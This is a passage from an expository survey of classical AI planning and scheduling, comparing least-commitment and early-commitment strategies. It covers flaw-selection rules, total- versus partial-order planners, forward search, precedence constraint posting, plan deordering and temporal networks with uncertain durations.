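Joslin and Pollack (1994), in *Least-Cost Flaw Repair*, extended the preference for forced flaws into a general rule of always taking the flaw with the lowest repair cost, whether it is a threat or a condition. This keeps the number of alternatives small when the planner has to guess, and it tends to expose dead ends early. Researchers on constraint satisfaction had used the same idea since the 1970s, assigning the most constrained variable first, and *VHPOP* (2011) classifies least-cost flaw repair as an instance of that rule. In the errand with four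 time slots, the rule would assign leaving first, because leaving could only go in slot 4. A later planner, Descartes, turns the planning problem itself into a constraint satisfaction problem.

Peot and Smith had found that planners searched less if they put off every threat with more than one repair. This could mean that threats benefit from delay, or only that delaying them makes a planner handle more forced flaws first. To find out which, Joslin and Pollack tested a planner that never delayed threats but always took the condition with the fewest possible suppliers. It searched much less than Peot and Smith's basic version, which delayed threats but took the newest condition. Full least-cost flaw repair was among the strategies that searched least, but it often took longer than the standard planner because it calculated repair costs at every stage. A faster variant calculated each flaw's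 cost only once and assumed it stayed the same.

Gerevini and Schubert's alternative, ZLIFO ("zero-commitment last-in first-out"), requires less counting. It starts with definite threats, then takes conditions that have no supplier or only one, and after that takes the newest condition. They argue that taking the newest condition keeps the planner working on one goal at a time. Suppose two independent goals each have ten possible methods, of which only the tenth works. A planner that finishes one goal before starting the other tries at most 20 methods, but one that switches between them may try up to 100 combinations, because it meets the same dead ends again with each alternative for the other goal.

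ZLIFO did far better on most of the hard problems in the experiments. The table gives the number of partial plans each strategy generated.

| Problem | ZLIFO | Least-cost flaw repair |
|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi, three disks | 253 | over 200,000, unsolved |
| Changing a flat tyre | 5,885 | 190,095 |
| Rail transport, easiest | 4,097 | 1,093 |
| Rail transport, harder | 17,482 | over 1,000,000, unsolved |
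| Rail transport, hardest | 31,957 | over 1,000,000, unsolved |

These results seemed to contradict Joslin and Pollack's, since ZLIFO does not consider the number of repairs once no condition is forced. But ZLIFO also treats separable threats differently. These are conflicts that exist only if a variable takes a particular value. ZLIFO leaves them until the end, by which time many have disappeared, whereas least-cost flaw repair may resolve them early. Gerevini and Schubert found that least-cost flaw repair could solve the Towers of Hanoi after generating 7,423 plans if separable threats were delayed. That is still many more than 253, but it suggests that the delay explained much of the difference.

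Pollack and colleagues tested this explanation by running ten strategies in the same planner on 43 problems. They measured each strategy's overrun, which is how many more partial plans it generated than the best strategy on the same problem. An overrun of 100% means twice as many. On the 33 problems in the basic set, the average overrun was 648% for least-cost flaw repair and 213% for ZLIFO. A strategy that combined least-cost selection with delaying separable threats had the lowest average of the ten. With a time limit, it was also about as fast as ZLIFO, despite the extra calculation.

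The case for repairing forced flaws first is stronger than the case for choosing the flaw with the fewest options when none is forced. One of the ten strategies repaired forced flaws first and, when there were none, the newest flaw. On the basic problems, it did almost as well as full least-cost flaw repair. Pollack and colleagues call the evidence on unforced flaws inconclusive, and they found no sign that repairing the newest one first was better.

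Their combined strategy also had clear failures. In the Tileworld problems, an agent has to pick up tiles and drop them into holes, so it must go to a tile before the hole. The starting point of each trip is unspecified at first, which makes the threats between the trips separable. Resolving these threats early forces the correct order. With the usual order of preconditions, every strategy that delayed these threats failed to solve at least one of the seven problems within 100,000 partial plans, after trying many routes from the hole to the tile. The strategies that solved all seven never needed more than 1,800 partial plans.

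Another set of problems involves taking a paycheck to the bank and a dictionary to work in a briefcase that has to end up at home. The briefcase starts at home, so the planner can satisfy the last goal by leaving it there or bringing it back. Because there are so few options, the combined strategy works on this goal before planning the errands and has to guess where the briefcase will be coming from. ZLIFO plans the errands first, which establishes the briefcase's location and leaves only the route home to plan. The low repair cost was misleading because it reflected only the options available at that moment and ignored what the rest of the plan would determine.

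Even so, ZLIFO's success on such problems does not show that a planner should generally take the newest condition first. When Pollack and colleagues started the briefcase at work instead, both strategies solved the problem quickly, ZLIFO with 178 partial plans and the combined strategy with 157. ZLIFO's performance also depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list each action's preconditions. When Pollack and colleagues reversed that order in the rail transport problems, ZLIFO could no longer solve the second one, but the combined strategy still could.

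## When postponing decisions saves search and when it costs more

The experiments on flaw selection compared partial-order planners with one another, so they did not test whether leaving actions unordered saves work. For many years most researchers assumed that it did, based on examples such as the Sussman anomaly. Minton, Bresina and Drummond examined that assumption in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* (1994), using a proof and experiments.

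### Two planners that differ in one step

They designed two planners for the comparison, a total-order planner called TO and a partial-order planner called UA. Both start with only the initial state and the goal, pick a condition that is currently false, and add an action that makes it true. TO inserts the new action at a definite place in a sequence, so it has to try every place between the last action that makes the condition false and the action that needs it to be true. UA orders the new action only against actions that interact with it, and it tries both orders of each such pair. Two unordered actions interact if one makes a precondition of the other true or false, or if one makes a fact true that the other makes false.

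UA orders interacting actions immediately, so every precondition in its plans is either true in all completions or false in all of them. UA therefore commits to more orderings than POP, which orders two actions only to create or protect a causal link.

The errand with the keys and umbrella has few enough possible plans to count. Suppose both planners add getting the keys, getting the umbrella, leaving and unlocking, in that order. Both drop any plan in which the person leaves too early, since no action leads back inside.

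| Actions in the plan | UA's plans | TO's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 1 | 1 |
| Keys, umbrella | 1 | 2 |
| Keys, umbrella, leave | 4 | 6 |
| Keys, umbrella, leave, unlock | 2 | 6 |

UA generates eight plans and TO generates 15. One of UA's plans is a solution, and it stands for all three of TO's.

The proof that UA's search tree is never larger than TO's matches each UA plan $U$ with a set $\mathcal{L}(U)$, which contains the linearizations of $U$ that TO builds through the corresponding series of choices. This set always contains at least one plan, and no TO plan belongs to the sets of two different UA plans. Therefore

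$$|tree_{UA}| \;\le\; \sum_{U} |\mathcal{L}(U)| \;\le\; |tree_{TO}|$$

In the third row of the table, UA's four plans have two, one, one and two linearizations, which together make up TO's six plans. The two trees are the same size only if all of UA's plans are completely ordered. Otherwise UA's tree is smaller, and it can be exponentially smaller.

UA does more work on each plan. TO can update a plan of $n$ actions in time proportional to $n$, while UA needs time proportional to $e$, the number of orderings it has recorded, which is somewhere between about $n$ and $n^2$. For ten actions, that makes UA slower by a factor of roughly ten at worst, while a single plan with ten unordered actions replaces millions of sequences. If both planners search breadth-first, which means examining all plans of one length before any longer ones, the ratio of their costs is

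$$\frac{\text{cost of TO}}{\text{cost of UA}} = \frac{\sum_U O(n_U)\,|\mathcal{L}(U)|}{\sum_U O(e_U)}$$

where the sums cover the plans that UA examines. The extra cost in the denominator grows slowly, and the number of linearizations in the numerator can grow very fast.

### The search strategy matters as much as the tree

Few planners search breadth-first, because it examines everything. Depth-first search follows one series of choices to its end and then backtracks to the most recent alternative, so it may find a solution after seeing only a small part of the tree. The size of the tree then matters less than where the solutions are.

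Minton and colleagues ran both planners depth-first on 44 random blocks-world problems, 25 times each. UA generally examined fewer plans and took less time, and its extra work on each plan hardly mattered. On seven of the problems with six-step solutions, TO's tree had a higher share of solutions than UA's, so that share does not explain UA's advantage.

They suspected that the solutions were clustered. One wrong choice near the top of the tree can lead to a large branch with no solutions, which a depth-first planner must search completely before trying another. The same branch may contain many times as many plans in TO's tree as in UA's. To test their suspicion, they switched both planners to iterative sampling, which makes random choices until it reaches a solution or a dead end and then starts again from the top. A planner using this method leaves a branch without solutions after one attempt,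 however large the branch is. UA's advantage disappeared, and the two planners examined about the same number of plans. Both did worse than with depth-first search, but the result shows that a smaller tree saves work only for a planner that would otherwise have to search the larger one.

In the errand, TO even succeeds more often than UA when choices are random. One of UA's four equally likely ways to place "leave" works, and then one of its two ways to place "unlock", so one attempt in eight succeeds. TO succeeds in one attempt in six, because several of its sequences are correct and it needs to find only one.

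Sacerdoti had given a different reason for postponing orderings. He argued that a planner can order actions more intelligently once it has more information about them. Minton and colleagues found that this advantage exists in principle. Suppose a plan contains actions 1 and 2, and the planner adds action 3 to supply something action 1 requires. Action 3 requires something that action 2 supplies, so the best order is 2, 3, 1. UA can still choose this order because it has left 1 and 2 unordered. If TO has already put 1 before 2, it can't reach that order by inserting action 3.

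To see how much this matters in practice, they gave both planners a rule called min-goals, which prefers the orderings that leave the fewest preconditions false. With depth-first search on the six-step problems, the rule improved UA's performance by 88% and TO's by 87%, so UA got almost no extra benefit from it. TO with the rule did better than UA without it, which means that a simple preference between orderings saved more work than leaving them open, even in a domain that had helped to motivate partial-order planning. This result covers only one rule in one domain, and they note that it is easy to design problems where UA would benefit more.

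### Postponing more than UA does

UA postpones less than is typical for a partial-order planner. Minton and colleagues tested whether postponing more would save more search, using MT, which is modelled on Chapman's TWEAK and leaves interacting actions unordered until some condition requires an order. On certain problems, MT's search tree is larger than UA's and even TO's.

MT's plans can overlap, so it may do the same work twice. Suppose a plan contains three unordered actions, and action 1 needs a condition that actions 2 and 3 can both supply. MT generates one plan in which 2 comes before 1 and another in which 3 comes before 1. The sequence 3, 2, 1 is a completion of both. Three actions have six complete orders but 19 partial orders, so a planner that searches overlapping partial orders can have more to examine than one that searches sequences.

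A planner can avoid the overlap by protecting each causal link against rival suppliers as well as threats. If action 2 supplies the condition, action 3 must come either before action 2 or after action 1, and the sequence 3, 2, 1 belongs to only one of the plans. But the problem does not require that extra ordering. *On the Utility of Systematicity* treats this as a tradeoff between redundancy and commitment, and attributes much of the work on removing redundancy to a belief that doing so would make planners more efficient. A planner that commits less may repeat itself more, and the repetition can add more search than the early choice would have.

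MT postpones more decisions about order. Descartes, the planner that turns a planning problem into a constraint satisfaction problem, can also postpone two choices that POP makes early: the supplier for a condition and the repair for a threat. Joslin and Pollack (1996), in *Is "Early Commitment" in Plan Generation Ever a Good Idea?*, used Descartes to test the effect of leaving those choices to constraints. Some of this further postponement helped, but postponing every decision could be inefficient, and they concluded that early commitment is sometimes a good idea.

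A likely reason is that constraint propagation depends on definite choices. If any of three actions could supply a condition, the planner can rule out very little elsewhere in the plan. Choosing one of them adds specific preconditions, orderings and threats that the planner can use to rule out other options. MOLGEN's designer had relied on the same effect when he let the program return to its least-commitment cycle after a single guess.

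### Actions whose effects depend on the order

UA needs little computation per plan because it uses a simple language for actions, in which an action always has the same effects. Many ordinary actions have conditional effects, which occur only in some situations. For example, moving a briefcase also moves a paycheck, but only if the paycheck is in the briefcase.

Chapman proved that conditional effects make it NP-hard to decide whether a fact is necessarily true in a partially ordered plan. All known methods for NP-hard problems take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is hard because an action's effects can depend on the order of the actions. If a plan leaves open whether the paycheck goes into the briefcase before or after the briefcase is moved, it also leaves open where the paycheck ends up, and the effects of other actions may depend on that location. With enough of these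 dependencies, there may be no faster method than trying the orders one by one. TWEAK repeatedly tested for necessary truth as it planned, so Chapman and others suspected that least-commitment planning would never cope with realistic actions.

UCPOP, which Penberthy and Weld published in 1992, handles conditional effects without running the full test for checking a plan, because, as Kambhampati and Nau stressed, building a plan does not require that test. When UCPOP uses a conditional effect to achieve a precondition, it adds that effect's condition to its agenda like any other precondition.

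Besides demotion and promotion, UCPOP needs a new remedy for threats, called confrontation, which adds a precondition to a step to prevent its harmful effect. Suppose the briefcase is at home with the paycheck inside, and the goal is to have the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home. The paycheck is already at home, so UCPOP links that part of the goal to Start, and moving the briefcase then threatens the link. Demotion and promotion won't work because the move can't come before Start or after End. UCPOP can instead add "the paycheck is not in the briefcase" as a precondition of the move, then meet it by adding a step that takes the paycheck out.

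Chapman's proof is still correct, and the difficulty remains. Checking each plan now takes little computation, but a threat can have three remedies instead of two, so the planner may have to search more plans.

Minton and colleagues kept the work per plan low in another way, by giving up some postponement. Their planner UA-C orders two actions if they might interact at all, even when the conditional effect that would make them interact may never occur. Every precondition is then either true in all completions of the plan or false in all of them, so the planner can find out which by checking any one completion. Some of the added orderings are unnecessary and make the search tree larger than it needs to be, but Minton and colleagues showed that it never becomes larger than the tree of a total-order planner with the same language.

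### What a definite state is good for

A planner that commits to an order can work out what the world will look like after each step. Veloso and Stone argued in *FLECS* (1995) that this knowledge is often worth the risk of committing too early. Their planner, FLECS (for "flexible commitment strategy"), keeps a simulated current state and can either subgoal or apply an action at each stage. When it subgoals, it chooses a condition that the plan still needs and an action to supply it, without deciding when the action will happen. When it applies an action it has already chosen, it puts that action next in the plan and updates the simulated state. This commits it to placing the action before everything it has not yet applied. If the commitment turns out badly, FLECS can backtrack and restore the earlier state.

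A switch called the toggle sets whether FLECS tries subgoaling or applying first. Always trying subgoaling first postpones ordering the actions for as long as possible, while always trying applying first orders them as early as possible. Veloso and Stone tried both settings on painting problems designed to bring out the difference.

In the first set of problems, the painter has one brush that never comes completely clean, so light colours have to be used before dark ones. Every colour is usable at the start, but painting something black rules out all the others. The set contains 150 problems with between one and 15 goals. When FLECS applied actions eagerly, it used a dark colour as soon as it had considered a dark object, then had to backtrack when it came to a lighter one. Its planning time grew exponentially with the number of goals. When it postponed the orderings, it collected all the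 painting actions first and then put them in a safe order. With a suitable rule for choosing actions, it never had to backtrack, and its planning time grew roughly linearly.

The second set has eight brushes, each of which can take any colour but only once. Postponing is the worse strategy here. FLECS picks brush 1 for the first goal but does not apply the action yet, so brush 1 is still unused in the simulated state. It therefore picks brush 1 for the next goal too, and the conflict is detected only later. With eager applying, brush 1 is already used in the simulated state when FLECS reaches the second goal, so it picks another brush.

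The second result is evidence against a particular mixture of delay and commitment. FLECS postponed ordering the painting actions but chose the brushes right away, using out-of-date information. A planner that could record "some brush that nothing else uses" might have avoided the mistake. FLECS could not record this because Veloso and Stone defined a separate painting action for each brush.

Neither setting works well on their third problem. Three walls must be painted red and two green, using two rollers that cannot be cleaned after use. The painter must assign a clean roller and a colour to each wall before filling the roller and painting. In the best plan, which has 12 steps, the painter assigns roller 1 to the three red walls, fills it and paints them, then does the same with roller 2 for the green walls. When FLECS postpones all orderings, it first assigns the same roller to every wall.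 When it applies actions eagerly, it fills the roller as soon as it has assigned one wall, so the roller is no longer clean and cannot be assigned to the others.

| Strategy | Time | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always apply first | 500 seconds | no |
| Always subgoal first | 500 seconds | no |
| Switched by hand | 4 seconds | yes |

In the successful run, Veloso and Stone had FLECS subgoal until it had considered all three red walls, apply actions until those walls were painted, and then return to subgoaling. At that point only roller 2 was clean, so FLECS easily chose it for the green walls. They argue that planning with variables would not have been enough, because FLECS would still have had to choose a roller before it could plan the steps that come before painting.

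The four-second result depended heavily on the people who chose when to switch, because they knew where the problem divided into parts. The experiment shows that good moments to commit can exist in the middle of a plan, but not how a program could find them on its own. Veloso and Stone suggest that a planner could switch after finishing one part of an abstract plan if it has reason to believe that later parts will not disturb the finished one, or that it could learn from experience when to switch.

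The explanation also applies beyond the painting problems. With a definite state, FLECS can check whether the goal is already true, which conditions still need work, which actions are possible now, and which of them looks easiest. In a partial-order plan, each answer may depend on orderings the planner has not chosen. The briefcase problem in the flaw-selection experiments was hard for a similar reason, since the briefcase's location was still undecided.

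### How planners that commit early took the lead

Veloso and Stone thought that searching forward through all the states reachable from the start could be very impractical, because there are often far too many. Within a few years, planners that searched forward from the start were among the fastest available.

The first challenge to partial-order planning came from Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in the mid-1990s. Graphplan first builds a graph that alternates between layers of facts that could be true and layers of actions that could be possible at each stage. It also marks pairs that exclude each other. It then searches the graph backwards from the goal for a plan, committing each action to a layer but leaving the actions within a layer unordered. In the errand, getting the keys and getting the umbrella can share the first layer, followed by unlocking and then leaving.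 Other researchers translated planning problems into logical formulas and gave them to fast general-purpose solvers.

Forward search commits to much more. *Marvin* (2011) explains that the planner can extend a sequence only by adding an action at the end, so every step commits the planner to an order, which is what Sacerdoti wanted to avoid.

A heuristic makes this workable by estimating how far each state is from the goal. FF, one of the best-known forward planners, estimates this distance by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions make facts true but never make any false. From the start of the errand, the easier version takes four actions. Getting either the keys or the umbrella reduces the estimate to three, so the planner can choose between them arbitrarily, which does no harm because both lead to a solution. Later, with the keys in hand and the door unlocked, the planner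 could leave without the umbrella. But getting the umbrella requires being inside, and no action leads back inside, so even the easier version has no solution and the planner can recognize the dead end at once.

The same kind of estimate would catch the mistake that made eager ordering slow in the one-brush problems. After the painter uses black, no action makes the brush fit for white again, so even the easier version of the problem has no solution. Sacerdoti's planner had to leave the order open until it could detect the conflict. A forward planner with a good estimate can often detect it as soon as it tries the wrong action, so the mistake wastes little search. The planner can compute the estimate only because it has committed to an order, which gives it the complete state that the estimate requires.

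Partial-order planners could borrow some of these techniques. RePOP, which XuanLong Nguyen and Subbarao Kambhampati presented in 2001, used a planning graph like Graphplan's to estimate how much work a partial plan still needed. It also postponed a choice that POP makes early. When either demotion or promotion could remove a threat, RePOP could record "one or the other" as a constraint and choose later. It was much faster than UCPOP, and it beat Graphplan in several domains where many actions can happen in parallel. VHPOP, by Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons, followed in 2003. It combined distance estimates with several flaw-selection rules and could also handle actions that take time. Its designers found it competitive with established planners of other kinds.

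The performance of these planners showed that poor guidance had caused much of the trouble, but partial-order search did not regain its former prominence. A partial plan has no single current state from which to measure distance, so the planner has to estimate the cost of each open condition and allow for actions already in the plan that might supply several of them. VHPOP does this by assigning a lower cost to a condition that an existing action could meet.

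By 2026, partial order was at least as important in finished plans as in the search for them. A planner can find a complete sequence first and remove needless orderings afterwards. Minton and colleagues had already pointed out that this removal takes negligible time compared with the search, so they considered flexible execution a weak reason to search with partial orders.

*The Value of Goal Commitment in Planning* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) adds "commit" actions to forward search. Once the planner has achieved part of the goal, it can commit to that part, and nothing later in that branch of the search may undo it. In the three-block problem, committing to "B on C" while C is still on A would be a mistake, because the robot could then never free A. After C has moved to the table, the same commitment is correct and spares the planner from considering ways to take the tower apart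 again. Pozanco and colleagues found that planners designed for speed produced better plans sooner in many domains when they had these actions. A wrong commitment can create a dead end, but the planner can return to branches in which it didn't make that commitment.

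## Schedules that leave times and orders open

A plan determines which actions to take and which must come before others. A schedule also sets their start times, and it must meet deadlines and divide up limited resources. Start times, like orders, can be fixed early or left open, but times are much easier to leave open.

### Simple temporal networks

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, devised a standard way to reason about times that nobody has chosen yet. A simple temporal network has a variable for each time point, such as the start of a task, and each constraint sets bounds on the difference between two time points:

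$$l_{ij} \le X_j - X_i \le u_{ij}$$

One extra time point, $X_0$, stands for hour 0, so a deadline is a bound on the difference between a time point and $X_0$.

Suppose a machine must run task A, which takes 3 hours, and task B, which takes 2, and finish both by hour 8. If A goes first, three constraints matter. Each sets an upper limit on the difference between two times, so the program can draw it as an arrow whose length is that limit. Here, $A$ and $B$ are the start times.

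| Constraint | As an upper limit | Arrow | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A starts at hour 0 or later | $X_0 - A \le 0$ | A to $X_0$ | 0 |
| B starts at least 3 hours after A | $A - B \le -3$ | B to A | −3 |
| B starts by hour 6 | $B - X_0 \le 6$ | $X_0$ to B | 6 |

Adding the inequalities along a path of arrows limits the difference between its endpoints, and the shortest path gives the tightest limit. The path from $X_0$ through B to A has length 6 − 3 = 3, so A must start by hour 3. The path from B through A to $X_0$ has length −3, so B can't start before hour 3. A can therefore start at any time in [0, 3] and B in [3, 6]. If B goes first instead, it can start in [0, 3] and A in [2, 5], so either order is feasible.

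Now suppose the material for A arrives at hour 4. The arrow from A to $X_0$ has length −4, and the round trip from $X_0$ to B to A and back has length 6 − 3 − 4 = −1. A negative round trip would require a time point to come before itself. Dechter and colleagues use the theorem that a network has a solution if and only if it contains no negative cycle. A therefore cannot go first, and constraint propagation shows that B must, starting in [0, 3], with A starting in [4, 5].

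A standard algorithm computes all the shortest paths among $n$ time points in time proportional to $n^3$. Dechter and colleagues proved that the program can then set the time points in any sequence without ever having to backtrack, as long as each value fits the shortest-path limits relative to those already set. When A goes before B, for example, either task can start at hour 3, but they would overlap if both did. If the program sets A to hour 2, the range for B shrinks to [5, 6].

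The order of the two tasks doesn't fit into such a network. Because the machine can run only one task at a time, B must start at least 3 hours after A or at least 2 hours before it, so the difference between their start times has two separate allowed intervals. Allowing just two intervals per pair makes it NP-hard to decide whether a solution exists. The obvious method picks one interval for every pair and checks the resulting simple network, but ten pairs of competing tasks already give $2^{10}$ = 1,024 networks. A scheduler can therefore leave all the times open until the end, but it still has to search through the possible orders.

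### Choosing orders by slack

In precedence constraint posting, the scheduler searches only for orderings between tasks that compete for a resource and leaves the start times to the temporal network. Smith and Cheng (1993) applied the method to job shops, where each job has an earliest start, a deadline, and a fixed series of tasks on different machines.

Their scheduler keeps track of the earliest time each task can start ($est$) and the latest time it can finish ($lft$). For two tasks $i$ and $j$ on the same machine, with durations $p_i$ and $p_j$, it computes how much spare time would remain if $i$ went first:

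$$slack(i \rightarrow j) = lft_j - est_i - (p_i + p_j)$$

In the example with A and B, the slack is 8 − 0 − 5 = 3 hours in either order. If A cannot start before hour 4, putting A first leaves 8 − 4 − 5 = −1 hours, while putting B first still leaves 3. If only one order has negative slack, the other order is required. If both have negative slack, no schedule exists from this point. If neither does, both orders remain possible.

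The scheduler posts all the forced orderings and propagates their effects on the times, which may force other orderings. When none is forced, it has to guess. It picks the pair with the smallest slack in either order, because later decisions could easily make that pair impossible to schedule. It then posts whichever order leaves more slack, which limits how much the guess rules out. Partial-order planners that repair the flaw with the fewest options choose what to work on in a similar way.

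Smith and Cheng tested this on 60 problems, each with ten jobs of five tasks on five machines. Their slack method solved 56, even though it never backtracked and so couldn't recover from a bad choice. A scheduler that fixed start times one by one solved 52, or all 60 with a better backtracking method. Another scheduler, which posted orderings after a more elaborate analysis of the demand for each machine, also solved all 60. The two that solved all 60 took 128 and 78 seconds on average, compared with 0.2 seconds for the slack method. Part of that gap comes from the programming languages, because the slack method ran in C and the others in Lisp.

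Smith and Cheng refined the rule after its four failures. One pair of tasks might have 3 hours of slack in one order and 20 in the other, while a second pair has 5 in either order. The original rule takes the first pair first because 3 is the smallest number, even though that pair could still be done in the order with 20 hours of slack. The refined rule divides each slack by a root of the ratio between the pair's smaller and larger slacks. With a square root, the 3 becomes about 7.7 and the 5 stays at 5, so the scheduler takes the second pair first. A version that combined square and cube roots solved all 60 problems in 0.3 seconds on average. Smith and Cheng chose those roots by trying several on the same 60 problems, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than the original 56.

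### Flexible from the start, or loosened afterwards

Precedence constraint posting produces a partial-order schedule, which fixes enough precedences to avoid resource conflicts and leaves start times open. If a task runs late, only the tasks that must follow it have to move, and the scheduler can quickly compute their new times from the temporal network.

A scheduler can also produce a partial-order schedule by first committing to a time and a machine for every task. Suppose a workshop has two identical machines and four tasks, P, Q, R and S. Q takes 3 hours and the others take 2 each. A fixed-time schedule could start P and Q at hour 0, R at hour 2 and S at hour 3. A procedure called chaining then links the tasks on each machine in order, P before R on one and Q before S on the other. The scheduler keeps these two orderings and discards the clock times. If P takes an hour longer than expected,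 R starts an hour later and S is unaffected.

*From Precedence Constraint Posting to Partial Order Schedules* (Policella, Cesta and colleagues, 2007) compares the two approaches. The pure least-commitment method starts with every schedule that meets the time constraints. It looks for tasks that could overlap and together exceed a resource's capacity, adds an ordering to prevent this, and repeats until no such conflict is possible. In the workshop, it would detect that P, Q and R could all overlap when there are only two machines. The other method finds a schedule with fixed times and then applies chaining.

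The test problems had several resources, each able to serve more than one task at once, and set minimum and maximum delays between the starts of tasks. The comparison covered computing time, schedule length, and two measures of how much a schedule leaves open. Flexibility is the share of task pairs with no fixed order, which is four out of six in the workshop. Fluidity is the average slack between two tasks, as a share of the time available, and indicates how well a schedule can absorb delays. Each measure is divided by its value before the scheduler adds any orderings, so 1 would mean that the schedule had lost no freedom.

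Banerjee and Haslum's *Partial-Order Support-Link Scheduling* (2011) reproduces the main results. The figures, except for the share of problems solved, are averages over the problems that every method in the 2007 comparison could solve.

| Tasks | Method | Solved | Seconds | Schedule length | Flexibility | Fluidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Least commitment | 97.8% | 0.19 | 55.5 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
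| 10 | Fixed times, then chaining | 98.2% | 0.03 | 46.7 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 30 | Least commitment | 82.2% | 10.94 | 116.1 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 30 | Fixed times, then chaining | 97.0% | 0.83 | 78.6 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Least commitment | 27.0% | 183.79 | 632.3 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 100 | Fixed times, then chaining | 99.3% | 0.48 | 374.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Finding a schedule with fixed times first was faster, solved more problems and gave shorter schedules than the least-commitment method at every problem size. With 10 and 30 tasks, this approach also gave more flexible schedules than the least-commitment method, which was designed for flexibility. Policella and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. With 100 tasks, the least-commitment schedules were more flexible, but they took almost 400 times as long to find and were about 70% longer.

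A likely reason is the same one that favoured forward search in planning. A fixed-time schedule has a definite demand for each resource at each hour, so a scheduler can immediately identify where demand is too high. When most orders are open, the scheduler has to guard against overlaps in every schedule that is still possible, including ones nobody would choose. It may then add orderings to prevent conflicts that would never have happened.

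When chaining loosens a fixed schedule, it can only keep orderings that the schedule already satisfies. In the workshop, "Q before R and P before S" would be another good partial-order schedule, but chaining can't produce it because R starts before Q ends in the fixed schedule. That alternative might absorb delays better if S could not start until long after P.

Banerjee and Haslum therefore tried to improve the direct approach. For each task, their scheduler chooses which earlier tasks will supply the resources it needs and records each transfer as a support link. These links are modelled on the causal links in partial-order planning, with resources in place of conditions. With 100 tasks, this method solved 60% of the problems and took 27 seconds on average to find a schedule, on a computer about twice as fast as the one used in the earlier tests. On the sets with 20 and 30 tasks, it solved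 slightly fewer problems than the older direct method but was much faster. It was still much slower than chaining and solved far fewer problems.

The support-link method can in principle search all partial-order schedules for the most flexible one, which chaining cannot do, but the gain was small in practice. With 30 tasks, searching for more robust schedules within a one-minute limit raised average flexibility from 0.250 to 0.257. Meanwhile, *Solve-and-robustify* (Policella, Cesta and colleagues, 2009) had presented better chaining procedures and found that their advantage grew with problem size. So far, the evidence favours committing first and loosening afterwards, at least for this class of scheduling problem.

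### Removing orderings from a finished plan

Plans can also be loosened. Minton and colleagues had argued that a planner could find a complete sequence and then remove its needless orderings in negligible time. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström 2011, first published in 1998) shows that whether this is true depends on how "needless" is defined.

A deordering of a plan removes some of its ordering constraints, adds none, and leaves a plan that still works. It is minimal if removing any other constraint would break the plan. A program can find a minimal deordering by removing unneeded constraints one at a time until all that remain are needed. This takes polynomial time if the program can check in polynomial time whether a partial-order plan works, as it can for ordinary STRIPS actions without conditional effects.

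A minimum deordering has the fewest orderings of all deorderings, and finding one is NP-hard. Suppose a plan consists of three deliveries followed by baking, which needs eggs and milk. The first delivery brings both, the second brings only eggs, and the third only milk. If baking waits only for the first delivery, the plan needs one ordering. But if the program starts by removing that ordering, baking has to wait for both of the other deliveries. The program can't remove either of these orderings, so it stops with a plan that is minimal but not minimum.

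With many deliveries and ingredients, finding the minimum means picking the fewest deliveries that together bring every ingredient. This is the minimum cover problem, a well-known hard problem that Bäckström's proof uses. The proof also shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the minimum, unless all NP problems can be solved much faster than researchers expect.

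A reordering may also add orderings or reverse them. Finding the reordering with the fewest orderings is NP-hard too, but reordering can achieve things that deordering cannot. In Bäckström's example, a toy car factory has one station that mounts the wheels and another that mounts the top, and the given plan mounts the wheels first. The plan's nine steps take 29 time units when carried out one at a time. Removing orderings lets some steps run in parallel and reduces this to 25. The main delay is the nine-unit wait for compressed air and inflated tyres before anything can go onto the chassis.

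Mounting the top first would use that time. The chassis would never wait, and its five steps would take 2 + 7 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 18 units (Bäckström's own figure is 16). A deordering can't make this change because it only removes orderings. Only one station can work on the chassis at a time, so the plan needs some order between wheels and top, and the original one has to stay even if it was chosen for no particular reason.

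The example also shows that "unordered" can mean either that two actions work in any order or that they can overlap. In a partial-order plan it means only the first, so Bäckström adds a separate list of pairs that must not happen at the same time. Finding a deordering with the shortest parallel execution takes only polynomial time for most common planning languages, but finding such a reordering is still NP-hard. These definitions remain in use, for example in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), which is about making finished plans more flexible.

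### When nobody can choose how long a task takes

In the temporal networks described so far, the scheduler can pick any start time within the bounds, and nothing else affects the outcome. But many real tasks have a duration that nobody chooses. A simple temporal network with uncertainty represents such a task by a contingent link, which gives the task's shortest and longest possible durations. The scheduler decides when the task starts but can only observe when it ends.

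A network can then pass three tests, which differ in what the scheduler knows when it decides:

- Strong controllability means that one set of start times, fixed in advance, works for every possible combination of durations.
- Dynamic controllability means that the schedule can always be finished in time by decisions based only on what has been observed so far.
- Weak controllability means that every combination of durations has a schedule that works, provided the scheduler knows the durations before it starts.

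Any network that passes the strong test also passes the dynamic test, and any that passes the dynamic test also passes the weak test. An example from baking shows how the three differ. A baker's dough takes between 2 and 4 hours to rise, and the baker can see when it is ready but can't predict when that will be.

| Requirement | Times that work if rising takes 2 hours | Times that work if it takes 4 hours | Strongest test passed |
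|---|---|---|---|
| Bake within 3 hours after the dough has risen | 2 to 5 | 4 to 7 | Strong |
| Bake within 1 hour after the dough has risen | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 | Dynamic |
| Switch on the oven 30 to 60 minutes before the dough has risen | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 3.5 | Weak |

For the first requirement, the baker can decide in advance to bake at hour 4, which works however long the dough takes, just as a crust works for any pie that Alice might want. No single time satisfies the second requirement, but the baker can wait until the dough has risen and then bake it. Waiting fails for the third because the baker can't tell by hour 1.5 whether the dough is quick or slow. The oven must be on by then if the dough is quick, but that is far too early if it is slow.

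*The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) makes this condition exact. A situation $\omega$ fixes the duration of every contingent link, and the history $H_t(\omega)$ records the durations of those that have ended before time $t$. A strategy is dynamic if, for any two situations and any time point $X$ that the scheduler controls,

$$X \text{ happens at } t \text{ in } \omega_1 \ \text{ and } \ H_t(\omega_1) = H_t(\omega_2) \ \Rightarrow\ X \text{ happens at } t \text{ in } \omega_2$$

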